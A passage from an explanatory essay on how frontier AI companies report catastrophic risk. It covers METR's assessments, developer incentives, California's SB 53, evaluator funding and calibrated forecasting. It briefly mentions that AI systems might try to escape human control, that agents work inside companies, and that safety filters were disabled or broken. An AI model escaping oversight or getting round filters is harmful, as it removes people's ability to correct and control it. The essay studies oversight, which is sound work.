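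That conclusion depends partly on the period used for comparison. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. If progress during the fastest sustained period had been 20% faster than in the period METR used, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The change from August's "not yet" may reflect three more months of progress as much as greater candour.

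### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

In its system cards, OpenAI mainly reports whether a model counts as "High" in an area such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind mainly reports whether a model has reached an alert threshold or a critical level. Readers learn what the model can do and which safeguards the company added, but not how likely the company thinks a disaster is.

An outsider could check some of these verdicts by repeating the tests. Comparing companies is harder. Anterola and colleagues found that companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify when one has been crossed or to say which company's are stricter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the commitments in 12 developers' policies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%,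 and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Because the scores cover only written commitments, they don't show whose risk estimates are most accurate. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Anthropic has also disclosed more of its own failures than its rivals have. The Next Web found no rival disclosure comparable to Anthropic's account of the disabled filters. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of risk reports at first but thought better of Anthropic after reading Anthropic's, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. Disclosure can make a careful company look worse than a silent one, so counts of published incidents can mislead readers who don't consider how hard each company looked for them.

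Using the same assessor for several companies avoids part of this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

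### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who approve a risk judgement also answer for the company's success. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, made the final decisions about thresholds and safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies.

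As an unusual check, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. As of the August report, the Trust had not done so.

Developers have a commercial incentive to understate danger, because a higher risk rating can mean delay, extra safeguards and lost customers. But they also have incentives to overstate it. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research can attract investors even as it alarms safety researchers, and a company that wants governments to restrain its rivals gains if people take the danger seriously. These incentives don't cancel out neatly, and could lead a company to stress how dangerous AI in general will become while reassuring readers about the model it is selling today.

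California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

The rule makes it risky for a developer to publish an estimate of 0.1% after recording 1% in internal documents. It is much harder to use against a vague word, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a risk was not "low". A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer "low" to any number, which would leave the public with statements that can't be scored for accuracy. The rule could in principle apply to exaggeration too. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and reports 3 in 1,000 as its estimate has misstated the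 risk, though it would probably plead good faith. It can avoid the problem by publishing both figures and labelling the difference as a margin.

Under securities law, a company about to sell shares has a stronger reason to mention risks than to omit them, because investors who lose money can sue over an omitted risk but have little reason to sue over an unnecessary warning. Anthropic therefore had an incentive to be cautious when it wrote "may imminently meet" in its filing. Readers should allow for that incentive, and for the opposite one in a report that accompanies a product.

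Outside evaluators have incentives as well. METR worked on the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without pay, but Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will also evaluate models from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

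### The case for publishing the evidence

According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic prefers to show sensitive evidence to evaluators instead of the public because some of it could help people misuse a model and some is commercially valuable. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access to its information, and they publish their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough while the science is so young. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because there are agreed rules for keeping them. But there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators such as METR to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers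 would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own view of what its findings meant.

Cotra expects three groups to benefit. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which currently lack the detail needed to copy a method. Independent scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but gain little from faster development, could join arguments that now take place mostly among company staff. The public could also judge the evaluators. A lenient evaluator is hard to spot when it publishes only a verdict.

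The strongest objection concerns the subject on which METR had to redact most. A rival might use evidence of why Anthropic's research has sped up to speed up its own, which would increase the danger that the disclosure was meant to reduce. McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds, while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. The argument applies much better to a training technique than to the incident that Claude thought Anthropic could have described in outline. It doesn't apply to a probability, because publishing "35% likely to be above two" instead of "not yet" would have revealed almost nothing to rivals about how Anthropic trains its models.

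### How outsiders could keep score

A risk report could include many forecasts that can be checked before the next report, even though nobody can score a rating of "low" for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. After finding that its filters had been off for eleven months, Anthropic could have stated the chance of discovering another such gap by February. It could also give the probability that METR's next estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up will exceed a factor of two, or that outsiders will break a new filter within a month.

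A few dozen forecasts in each risk report would soon help show whether a developer is calibrated. Suppose each report gives 50 unwelcome events a 10% chance each. After two reports, a calibrated developer should have seen about ten of the 100 events happen. If 20 had happened, the developer would almost certainly be understating its risks, because a calibrated developer would see 20 or more only about once in 500 times. This calculation requires the forecasts to be largely independent, so 50 questions about the same filter would not work. With a report every three to six months, outsiders would have this evidence within a year.

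They would also need each report to restate earlier ratings based on what the company has since learned, as Anthropic did for February, and to apply the old threshold alongside any new one. If publishing a forecast would reveal a secret, the company could give the forecast to METR in advance, and METR could later publish the score without the question.
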